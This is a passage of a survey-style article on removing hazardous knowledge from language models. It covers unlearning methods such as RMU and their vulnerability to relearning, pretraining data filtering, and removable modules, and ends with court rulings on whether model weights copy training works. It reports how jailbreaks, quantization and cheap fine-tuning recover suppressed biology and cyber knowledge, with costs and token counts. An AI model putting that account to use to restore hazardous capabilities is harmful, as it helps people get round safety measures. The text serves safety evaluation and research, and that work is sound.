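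The same paper introduced an unlearning method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that the inner layers compute while the model reads a text. RMU fine-tunes the model to reduce

‖h(hazardous text) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary text) − h<sub>original</sub>(ordinary text)‖²,

where h is the activation vector at one layer, u is a random direction, and c and α are fixed numbers. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text toward a meaningless value. The second keeps the activations on ordinary text where they were. Nothing in the formula requires the knowledge to leave the weights, as long as the activations on hazardous text are scrambled.

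An early version of the method, called CUT, used a direction calculated as the difference between the activations for "You are a novice at" a topic and "You are an expert at" it, rather than a random direction. CUT lowered the biology score of Zephyr 7B, a small open-weight model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, and its cybersecurity score from 42.9% to 24.9%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But the model lost much of its knowledge of virology and computer security, the MMLU subjects closest to the target.

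Li and colleagues also checked whether CUT merely hid the knowledge. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to pick the right answers. The probes did only slightly better than guessing. The researchers also tried an automated jailbreak that had worked on a larger model in under 50 steps. On the unlearned version of that model, it produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, though they tested just one question per subject. Li and colleagues concluded that the change was more than superficial.

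That conclusion was too strong because, as Deeb and Roger point out, probes also fail on RMU models from which other people's jailbreaks still extract the knowledge. A linear probe can find only information that appears in the activations in a simple form, so scrambling the activations may hide knowledge that is still in the weights. Li and colleagues left retraining outside their threat model, arguing that a company that keeps its weights private can apply unlearning just before it serves the model.

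### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

A relearning test briefly retrains an unlearned model to see whether it recovers the removed knowledge faster than a model could learn it for the first time. The simplest version retrains the model on the removed facts and then tests it on the same facts. A high score is hard to interpret, because the retraining may have taught the model the answers.

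Deeb and Roger avoided this by splitting the facts to be unlearned into two groups, chosen so that learning one group doesn't help with the other. For example, learning the date of one event doesn't teach a model the date of an unrelated event. They applied unlearning to both groups, retrained the model on the first, and tested it on the second. Retraining on the first group only undoes the model's general tendency not to answer, so if the model then answers questions about the second group correctly, those facts must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

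Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The facts came from a list of dated twentieth-century events, from MMLU, and from a version of WMDP without questions that overlapped. The unlearning methods were RMU, a method that reverses training on the target facts while training normally on other text, and training on incorrect answers. Deeb and Roger applied them to facts written as plain text, but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, so a model couldn't pass by forgetting just one format. They measured

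recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

The recovery rate for facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% for every method, among models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the knowledge they were meant to keep.

The 88% recovery rate overstates how much of the information survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 60%, a model with no knowledge left would still score 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would correspond to a score of 53%, or about four-fifths of the original model's margin over guessing. With 157 questions and two runs, each accuracy is also uncertain by up to 5.5 percentage points, but most of the knowledge was clearly still there.

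To check that retraining on some facts doesn't teach others, Deeb and Roger paired invented names with random birth years. A model that had never seen these facts scored at most 31.2% on one group after retraining on the others. They then taught the birth years to a model by fine-tuning and tried to remove them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three methods, but still high for RMU. Facts recently added by fine-tuning therefore seem easier to remove than facts from pretraining, and a developer who tests a removal method only on newly added facts may overestimate how well it works.

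In a harder test, they taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The layers that held the birthdays were unchanged, so the knowledge had to still be in the weights. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, while accuracy on similar birthdays that the model was meant to keep was 82%. Retraining on some of the targeted birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the rest to 83%.

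The test can prove that knowledge remains, but not that it is gone. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the network, so uncovering some facts leaves the others hidden. The test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which are hard to divide into independent facts.

### Recovered knowledge and collapsed models

Ataee and Triantafillou ran a relearning test on Llama 3.1 8B after using different methods to unlearn WMDP biology and cybersecurity. RMU models regained 27 percentage points of accuracy, and models treated with an adaptive variant of RMU regained 30. The table compares these two methods with one that severely damaged the model and one that barely changed it. Losses in the table are percentages of the original score, and the neighboring subjects are virology, college biology and computer security.

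| Method | Loss on hazardous questions | Loss on neighboring subjects | Points regained by relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 48.4% | 27.9% | 27 |
| Adaptive RMU | 53.9% | 49.2% | 30 |
| Gradient ascent (reversed training) | 55.1% | 57.4% | 0 to 1.2 |
| Obliviate | 0.6% | 0.0% | −0.2 to 0.6 |

Gradient ascent reduced the model to guessing. If that means a score of 25%, the original score was about 56%, and RMU's 48.4% relative loss was about 27 points. Relearning then recovered almost all of that loss. By the same calculation, the adaptive variant lost 30 points, and relearning recovered the same amount.

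In *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues show that some evaluations put substantial new information into the model, which would make re-teaching look like recovery. Re-teaching doesn't seem to explain most of the gain here. The Obliviate model had lost almost nothing but still got about 44% of the questions wrong, and the same relearning raised its score by at most 0.6 points. If the procedure were teaching new answers, that score should have risen more.

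Multiple-choice scores can also overstate recovery. The forum post *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* judged only 40–47% of the answers that models had regained on WMDP to be genuine. The rest came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. An auditor should therefore also read the model's explanations to find out whether recovered knowledge would be useful to anyone.

Gradient ascent has the best result in the last column of the table because it left the model unable to do much of anything. It multiplied the model's perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text by about a thousand. Resistance to relearning is evidence of removal only if the model still works, and a collapsed model may still contain the knowledge. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%, and retraining still brought back most of the targeted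 facts.

Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how unlearning changed the sensitivity of the model's predictions to each weight, calculated as the squared slope of the loss averaged over a set of texts. RMU changed these sensitivities by 7.05% on hazardous text, 6.04% on related text and 0.24% on general text. Gradient ascent changed them by 4.17%, 6.86% and 15.26%. A large change on general text is therefore a warning sign that a model may be resisting relearning because it has collapsed. Models with larger changes on hazardous text tended to regain more, so a large change there is not evidence that the knowledge was removed.

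### A secret that returned in one step

Fast relearning and a successful probe can both suggest that an unlearned model still contains some of the information it was meant to lose, but neither is conclusive. Rupa and Andy (2026) report an extreme case in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*. They trained a tiny transformer with about 810,000 parameters to complete a sentence with a secret, then edited its weights until it almost never produced the secret. One step of training on the secret brought the probability of producing it back above 90%. A linear probe could still distinguish the memorized sentence from a control with perfect accuracy.

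The edited model took one step of training on the secret and the unedited model took two, so the count is too coarse to show much. The test also trained on the secret itself, which Deeb and Roger avoided, and it lacked a comparison with a network that had never learned the secret. When Rupa and Andy instead trained the edited model on other text for 50 steps, the secret's probability stayed below 0.3%. The perfect probe score is also weak evidence. Rupa and Andy acknowledge that, with one secret per model, the probe could succeed by recognizing that particular sentence.

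A second experiment gives better evidence. Rupa and Andy trained a model on nine secrets and tested the probe each time on a secret left out of the probe's training. They then fine-tuned the model to match the outputs of another network that had never memorized any secrets. The probability of producing a secret fell to about 0.00003, but the model's activations still differed from the other network's. The probe scored 0.922 on the fine-tuned model and at most 0.661 on the other network.

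Even this doesn't show that anyone could recover the secrets. Rupa and Andy studied Pythia 70M, a small open-weight language model, and removed the direction the probe used from one layer's activations. The model still recited its memorized texts almost as before. The probe therefore detects something largely separate from what produces the text, and a probe may still detect a trace of memorization after the text can no longer be recovered.

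Auditors can also misread a probe in the developer's favor. After one kind of unlearning, a probe had an accuracy of 0.189, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing every answer gives an accuracy of 0.811, so an auditor who took the low score to mean that the memory was gone would be wrong.

### Why the largest components recover first

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for why models quickly recover unlearned knowledge in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*. They computed the principal components of a model's activations on the text to be forgotten, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components account for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed these components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change. The many minor components changed less during unlearning, but those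 changes were harder to reverse.

Their mathematical account treats the network as approximately linear during fine-tuning. After T steps of relearning, the share of the change that has been reversed along a component is roughly

1 − e<sup>−cσ²T</sup>,

where σ² is the variance of the activations along that component and c is a constant. Suppose one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the larger one, it has reversed only about 3% along the smaller. The dominant components reflect what many texts on the topic have in common, so training on any of those texts pushes them back the same way. Along minor components, the pushes from different texts tend to cancel out.

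This suggests aiming unlearning at the minor components. Xiao and colleagues' method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with two earlier techniques. MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR removes dominant components from the gradients. The table gives scores for Llama 3.1 8B on WMDP cybersecurity questions, using Deeb and Roger's split between retraining and test facts.

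| Method | After unlearning | After relearning | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – (57.6% before) | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The best combination regained less than 6 points, and less than 4 on biology, compared with 26 and 23 for plain RMU. MCU alone hardly helped RMU, and much of the improvement came from CIR. But CIR also steers the update away from dominant components, so the results fit the explanation. To test this directly, Xiao and colleagues removed the same number of middle-ranking or random components instead, and the scores after relearning rose from 31.6% to 36.9% and 37.6%, respectively.

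General damage can't explain this resistance, since the MMLU score barely changed. Damage to neighboring subjects is harder to rule out, because MMLU averages over many subjects. In Ataee and Triantafillou's test, the adaptive variant of RMU roughly halved the model's accuracy on neighboring subjects but left its perplexity on ordinary text unchanged. A developer should therefore report scores for virology and computer security separately. Xiao and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks or quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision and has restored supposedly unlearned knowledge in other studies.

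### Other methods that resist relearning

*Mitigating Private Data Leakage in LLMs with Whiteout* (Ha, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that fine-tunes a model on a false birthday, email address or home address for a person who has asked for protection. Whiteout aims to make the true value no more likely than any wrong answer, which comes close to removal in Deeb and Roger's sense. About ten training examples were enough. Ha and colleagues report that relearning, quantization and jailbreaks all failed to undo the protection across seven models.

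Whiteout replaces one link between a person and a value, so its success doesn't carry over easily to a field of science, where each fact connects to many others. Deeb and Roger's third method also trained the model on wrong answers, and retraining brought the right ones back. That method used every wrong option for each question, while Whiteout uses a single false value, and the difference may matter. A developer who applied Whiteout to scientific facts would also be deliberately teaching the model falsehoods.

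Another approach is to distill the unlearned model into fresh weights, which means training a new, randomly initialized network to imitate its outputs. Suppressed knowledge that never affects those outputs would not be passed on to the new network. Rupa and Andy's imitation experiment doesn't count against this idea, because their student started from the weights that had memorized the secrets. The main weakness is that an unlearned model's token probabilities may still carry traces of knowledge that no longer appears in its generated text. Training a whole new network also gives up much of the compute savings that make unlearning attractive.

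The best comparison for an unlearned model is a model retrained without the data. Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) used one in *From Dormant to Deleted*, a study of image classifiers. Under a relearning attack, the retrained model's accuracy on the removed images stayed at 50%, while models from many different unlearning methods regained accuracy on them. Siddiqui and colleagues could predict a model's resistance from how far unlearning had moved its weights, and they used this to design more resistant methods.

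This need not contradict Ataee and Triantafillou, who found more recovery in models with larger changes on the target. They measured sensitivity instead of distance, and their comparison included models like Obliviate's, which had changed very little and had nothing to regain. Distance alone can't establish removal, because gradient ascent can also move weights a long way by wrecking the model.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 187 works, argue that tests should cover nearby settings of the weights as well as the finished weights, because knowledge that a small change can restore is only shallowly forgotten. Their formal guarantees against such recovery apply to certified unlearning, which adds noise during fine-tuning to make the result statistically hard to distinguish from a model trained without specified data. The guarantee resembles differential privacy and shares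 the limits of untraining, since a model can satisfy it and still know the facts in the removed data if a remaining textbook teaches them.

### What a developer can claim after each test

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Scores near chance on direct questions | The model seldom gives these answers to questions in this format. |
| Jailbreaks fail | These particular attacks don't work. |
| A probe scores at chance, even with its answers reversed | This kind of classifier can't find the knowledge in the activations tested. |
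| Removed facts return no faster than in a model that never learned them | Retraining gains no measurable head start from the old knowledge. |
| Retraining on some facts doesn't bring back independent ones, and the model still works | The tested facts resist this method and amount of retraining. |
| Retraining brings nothing back, but the model has collapsed | None about removal. |
| Exact retraining or certified unlearning | The specified documents have no influence on the weights, or a strictly limited one. |

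If users can only send prompts, suppressing hazardous knowledge may be enough, provided the suppression withstands jailbreaks. A company that also lets customers fine-tune its model would have to repeat the unlearning after each customer's training, or at least test whether the knowledge has returned.

For an open-weight model, a low WMDP score is little evidence of how much hazardous knowledge recipients could recover by retraining it. Before release, the developer should run Deeb and Roger's test with as much retraining as a determined recipient could carry out, and publish the amount of retraining along with the model's scores on neighboring subjects. None of this helps if the original weights are already public, and comparing the two versions may then reveal what the developer removed.

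If a developer's tests recover none of the unlearned knowledge, the developer can report that result but can't conclude that the knowledge is gone from the weights. A developer who hasn't yet trained the model can instead leave the hazardous text out of the training data.

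## Models that never saw the hazardous text

A model can't reveal facts it never learned, so filtering the training data should be a stronger safeguard than unlearning, provided the filter catches enough of the hazardous text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text on dual-use biology, which has both peaceful and harmful applications. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand.

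### Filtering 410 million documents

The training data consisted of about 410 million web documents, followed by a smaller final batch with more science and more questions and answers. To build a blocklist, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract specialist terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics, then kept 6,178 of the terms. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the data. This check took little compute and cleared almost 92% of the web documents. A classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labeled documents, was then used to select which of the remaining documents to remove.

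The "strong" filter used only the blocklist and removed everything it flagged, which was 8.4% of the main data and 9.4% of the final batch. The "weak" filter used the classifier on the final batch only and removed 5.0% of it. All the models trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some of the remaining text twice. Even with the classifier applied throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the amount of computation.

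On a labeled test set, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents on the target topics, but more than half of what it flagged was about other topics.

### Effects on biology and general knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP. They found that a model could score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a cloze test, which doesn't show the options and computes the probability of each answer separately, so the model can't compare them. Guessing scores about 25% on both tests.

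| Training data | Multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU (academic subjects) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering hardly changed general ability. The filtered models scored close to chance on the cloze test but clearly above it on multiple choice, perhaps because the options gave some clues or ordinary biology was enough to work out some answers. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, filtered with the same blocklist, raised the scores of both the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one by only two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the low scores.

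Even the unfiltered model had learned little about the hazardous subjects. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is similar in size but had far more training, scores 64.6% on the same multiple-choice questions. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a weak model from learning this material, but it doesn't show how well filtering would work on a strong one.

### Filtering compared with safeguards added later

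The comparison models were trained on the unfiltered data and then given a safeguard called circuit breaking. Like RMU, it scrambles a finished model's activations on hazardous text and preserves them on ordinary text. One version also used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the activations to provoke unwanted answers and trains the model not to give them. Before any tampering, these models did about as well as the filtered ones, slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse on the cloze test.

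Fine-tuning produced a much larger difference. O'Brien and colleagues trained the models for two passes over 24,453 papers on the target topics. They also tried the same amount of fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats, which quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. Since the articles didn't teach the filtered models the answers, the circuit-broken models must already have had the knowledge in their weights.

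A filtered model is the natural reference point for any claim that an unlearning method has removed knowledge, because a relearning test needs a model of the same size and design that never learned it. O'Brien and colleagues have published both their filtered models and a matching unfiltered model, so a researcher can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and compare how fast it relearns the knowledge with how fast a filtered model learns it.

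The attack ran for 10,000 steps, but that doesn't establish how much fine-tuning would break the safeguard. Its 300 million tokens were only about 0.06% of the amount the model had already been trained on, and a later study of protein models put the cost of reversing the safeguard at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

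### Information in the prompt

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A search tool could supply such text automatically, although a person with the same tool could read the text directly.

Circuit breaking helps here because it disrupts the processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted questions accompanied by the abstract. They were also more resistant than models with filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 solved examples or when the attacker altered the activations directly. The two methods complement each other because filtering withstands fine-tuning and circuit breaking limits the use of supplied information.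 No combination withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then put the abstract in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues also mixed altered versions of the biology papers, containing false information, into the final training batch. They expected this to make the facts harder to learn later, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the altered papers often raised the models' scores.

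Filtering also seems to work better for precise facts than for general behavior, because a model needs specific documents to learn an obscure laboratory result but can learn rudeness from almost any source. In tests on smaller models from another group, removing toxic and harmful text from the training data made the models only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning, and it made them more vulnerable to prompts with harmful examples.

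### Filtering individual words

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole document, even if only one sentence is hazardous. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2 learned some French from short phrases scattered through English documents. They filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. Training ignored the model's predictions for those tokens and, in one version, also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

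The 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with placeholders predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the training compute. For document filtering, the figure was about one-thirtieth. Undoing the placeholder method took 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as undoing the unlearning method RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as many. Document filtering's advantage over RMU was much smaller than the advantage O'Brien and colleagues found over circuit breaking.

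Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found filtering alone even easier to undo. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text and counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. These are the results for models with about a billion parameters:

| Method | Fine-tuning tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 100,000 |
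| Document filtering, then RMU | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 2,090,000 |

A hundred thousand tokens is less than the text of a typical novel. The contrast with the 300 million tokens in "Deep Ignorance" is probably largely due to a difference in what was measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, long before it can answer specialist questions. The models also differed in size, and the filters covered different subjects.

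The last row shows the method Glarou and Jaggi propose. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the software takes one step of reversed training on some of the removed documents, which makes the model worse at predicting them. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times at 113 million parameters to 20 times at a billion. The method also somewhat weakened the model's knowledge of biology, the nearest subject it was supposed to keep. A developer who used this method could no longer say that the hazardous text was kept out of training, because the text directly shaped the weights.

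### Viral proteins

Specialized biology models provide a more direct test, and developers often publish their weights. A protein language model treats a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Their strictest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the data.

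Filtering had more effect on larger models. In one task, models predicted how mutations change a protein and were scored by how well their rankings correlated with laboratory measurements. On viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 for both. Much of the effect on viral proteins came from a single family, the retroviruses.

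Undoing the filter also took more computation in larger models. Restoring the ability to fill in viral proteins took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is 10<sup>18</sup> calculations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. Even the highest of these would cost only about $80 in processor time. Training data would be easy to find, because most of the relevant sequences are public.

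It isn't clear that larger language models are harder to retrain in the same way. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to recover, while in the protein models the share of training tokens rose with size. Part of the disagreement may come from what the shares are measured against, since Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more text and Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. But in the *DETER* experiments, the absolute number of tokens needed to undo document filtering also fell slightly with size, from 130,000 to 100,000. The attack still takes more compute on a larger model because each token takes more compute to process.

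The protein study also shows that permitted data can restore part of a filtered ability. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins only. This closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score on viral mutations, and 33% of the gap on a separate set of tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning, so it stayed ahead. Even if a filter removes every viral protein, a model can still work out something about viruses from the general biology that remains.

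### Confining a topic to removable weights

Another approach keeps the hazardous text in the training data but directs what the model learns from it into weights that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserve a few units in each layer for the topic. Training then follows three rules:

- On text labeled hazardous, only the reserved weights change.
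- On text labeled safe, the software switches the reserved weights off, so the model learns to work without them.
- On unlabeled text, all the weights can change.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The method works well on documents that a filter would miss, because once the reserved weights specialize in a topic, unlabeled text on that topic also changes mostly those weights. In a test with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge, a small model's training data included 144 million tokens of unlabeled Spanish. After the reserved weights were set to zero, the model was only as good at Spanish as ordinary training on 965,000 Spanish tokens would have made it.

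Shilov and colleagues also removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning took 350 steps to restore the lost performance, compared with 325 to 350 for filtered models and 50 for RMU. Training took about 5% more compute to reach the same general performance.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each of four topics, including virology and cybersecurity, its own removable module in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. A developer can then serve different versions of one model to different users, instead of training a separate filtered model for each. Removing modules worked about as well as filtering in models with up to 5 billion parameters, and much better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. In that case, the model without the modules did as well on the removed topics as an ordinary model 60% of the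 way through training, while the filtered model did as well as one 85% of the way through. The study's fine-tuning attacks used only about half a million tokens, so they are weak evidence of how the method would hold up against a determined attacker.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) objects that withholding some parameters defeats the purpose of an open release. This objection matters if the developer plans to give the modules separately to trusted users, but a developer who deletes them can still publish a complete working model. The remaining weights may still have learned from the hazardous text, because in Roland and colleagues' main experiment about half the batches on the four topics also updated the shared weights.

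### What an auditor can check from the weights

OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss by reusing GPT-4o's filters for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its description of pretraining doesn't say how much text was removed or give the filters' error rates. OpenAI also fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology, and its safety advisory group concluded that this version stayed below the company's "High" risk threshold. This is useful evidence about the released model, but measuring the filters' effect would require comparing it with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) compared filtered and unfiltered models. Filtering lowered accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random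 guessing.

An auditor with only the weights has a better chance of disproving a claim that the training data was filtered than of confirming it. If the model recites a hazardous document, the filter missed at least one copy of that text. If fine-tuning on unrelated text brings back detailed answers, the model had learned them and something was suppressing them. Relearning speed is another clue. Rathi and Radford found that an RMU model's loss on medical text dropped steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began, while the loss of filtered models fell more gradually.

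Slow relearning is consistent with filtering but doesn't prove it. Models with deleted modules, or with suppression during training, also relearn slowly even though they trained on the hazardous text. A small or briefly trained model may know little about the subject even if its training data wasn't filtered. The auditor also needs an unfiltered model of the same design to judge what counts as slow. Maiwald and colleagues describe this problem with Evo 2, an open-weight genome model whose developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Fine-tuning on the missing genomes improved some of its abilities, but nobody knows how well an unfiltered version would have performed.

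Membership inference is too unreliable on large models to establish whether hazardous text was in the training data. An auditor also can't tell from the weights what filtering rules the developer used or how much text those rules removed. The auditor needs the filter itself, its error rates on labeled documents, and a random sample of the text that passed. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that none of the leading developers who mentioned filtering had given precise details of this kind.

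## Courts on whether a model contains a copy

In November 2025, two European courts ruled a week apart on whether a model's weights can be a copy of works in its training data. A Munich court held that OpenAI's language models contained copies of the lyrics of nine songs, while a London court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion contained no copies of photographs from the picture agency Getty Images. The courts were largely answering different questions, because Getty didn't argue that the weights stored its photographs, but commentators often treat the rulings as opposites.

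Whether weights count as a copy matters most to people who distribute them. If weights are a copy of a novel, publishing, hosting or downloading them may infringe copyright even if the model never produces a page of it. If they aren't, the copyright owner can object only to copies made for training and to the model's outputs.

### Nine song lyrics in ChatGPT

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over lyrics by nine well-known German authors. GEMA argued that simple questions to OpenAI's chatbot produced large parts of the lyrics word for word, according to *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing. On November 11, 2025, the court granted an injunction and damages, and ordered OpenAI to disclose information. It dismissed a claim that attributing altered lyrics to the authors had violated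 their personality rights.

EU law lets copyright owners control reproduction "by any means and in any form". A Munich court held that the parameters of the model behind ChatGPT were copies of song lyrics because they contained the lyrics in a reproducible form. It didn't matter to the court that the file holds only numbers from which software calculates probabilities. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the court found both the memorization and the outputs infringing.

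OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole. It also relied on the EU's text and data mining exception, which lets people copy works they can lawfully access to analyze them by computer, unless the owner has opted out. According to Mondaq's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright*, the court accepted this defense for copies made to prepare the analysis but rejected it for memorization, which leaves the work itself in the model and harms the owner's ability to profit from it.

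The court was right to infer that if a chatbot produces several verses almost word for word without looking them up on the web, the words must have come from its weights. At the *LLMZip* rate of about 2.8 bits per token, a typical 50-token passage that a model has never seen has a probability of about 2<sup>−140</sup>, or one in 10<sup>42</sup>. Rhymes and repeated choruses make lyrics easier to guess than prose, but not nearly enough to make guessing a plausible explanation. A question that gives only a song's title doesn't supply the words either.

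*Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the IPKat copyright blog, argues that the model contains no physical copy and that the court wrongly equated statistical representations with fixed copies. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* similarly criticizes the court for mislabeling memorization as reproduction. But a COIN file also consists only of network weights, and emailing one sends the photograph it encodes.

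A better criticism is that the court didn't say how hard recovery can be before the weights stop counting as a copy. According to the IPKat post, the mere possibility of reconstructing a work was enough to make them one. Taken literally, that standard would cover the passages of *The Da Vinci Code* that Llama 3.1 70B encodes so weakly that sampling one could take longer than the age of the universe. Simple questions were enough to extract the nine lyrics, so the court could decide the case without setting a limit.

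Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as permitting training under the exception if it doesn't lead to memorization. But memorization isn't a separate step that a developer can leave out, so a developer may learn whether a model meets this condition only by testing it after training.

The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the ruling covers only these nine lyrics. The ruling also isn't final. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells' case tracker entry, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, lists the appeal as pending.

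### Six songs in a music generator

The same Munich court extended this reasoning to music on July 31, 2026, in GEMA's case against the American company Suno. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* describes the lawsuit over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Suno didn't dispute that it had trained two versions of its music generator on them. The court held that the models on German servers contained copies of the songs, because technical means could make the songs perceptible from the parameters.

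Conventus Law lists four prohibited acts: copying the songs for training in the United States, memorizing them in the model in Germany, offering the model to the public, and producing the outputs. The ban on offering the model matters most to anyone who distributes one, because the court treated the offer itself as an infringement, separate from anything a user generates.

The evidence of memorization is harder to assess than in the OpenAI case. GEMA's prompts contained each song's lyrics, its title and a style instruction, so the words in the output don't show what the weights contain. Lyrics also determine some of a song's rhythm. The melody and harmony are better evidence because the prompts didn't specify them. Suno argued that its weights contained only learned patterns and that GEMA's narrow prompts had caused the similarity. The court rejected both arguments and ruled out coincidence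 because the matches were long and complex.

GEMA entered each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court held that repetition alone didn't steer the outputs, which is right, but more attempts give more chances for a coincidental match. If an unrelated melody had a one-in-100 chance of sounding similar enough, 176 attempts would produce at least one match 83% of the time. If the chance were one in a million, that figure would be only 0.02%. A good control would be to enter the lyrics of songs written after the model's training, as Cooper and colleagues tested Llama models on books from 2025. Morrison Foerster expects the court's finding on the prompts to be a focus of any appeal.

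### Getty's photographs and Stable Diffusion

Getty first claimed that Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, had copied its photographs for training. Getty dropped this claim at the end of the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. The main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which means dealing in infringing copies that someone has already made.

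Mondaq's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its (secondary) copyright infringement claims* explains that sections 22 and 23 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act required Getty to show that Stability had imported an "article" that was an infringing copy, and that Stability knew or had reason to believe it was one. Under the Act, an imported article can be an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

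In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that making the model's weights would have infringed its copyright if it had been done in the UK (Adde, 2026). Training involves copying photographs, so on this argument the model is an infringing copy whether or not any photograph remains in it.

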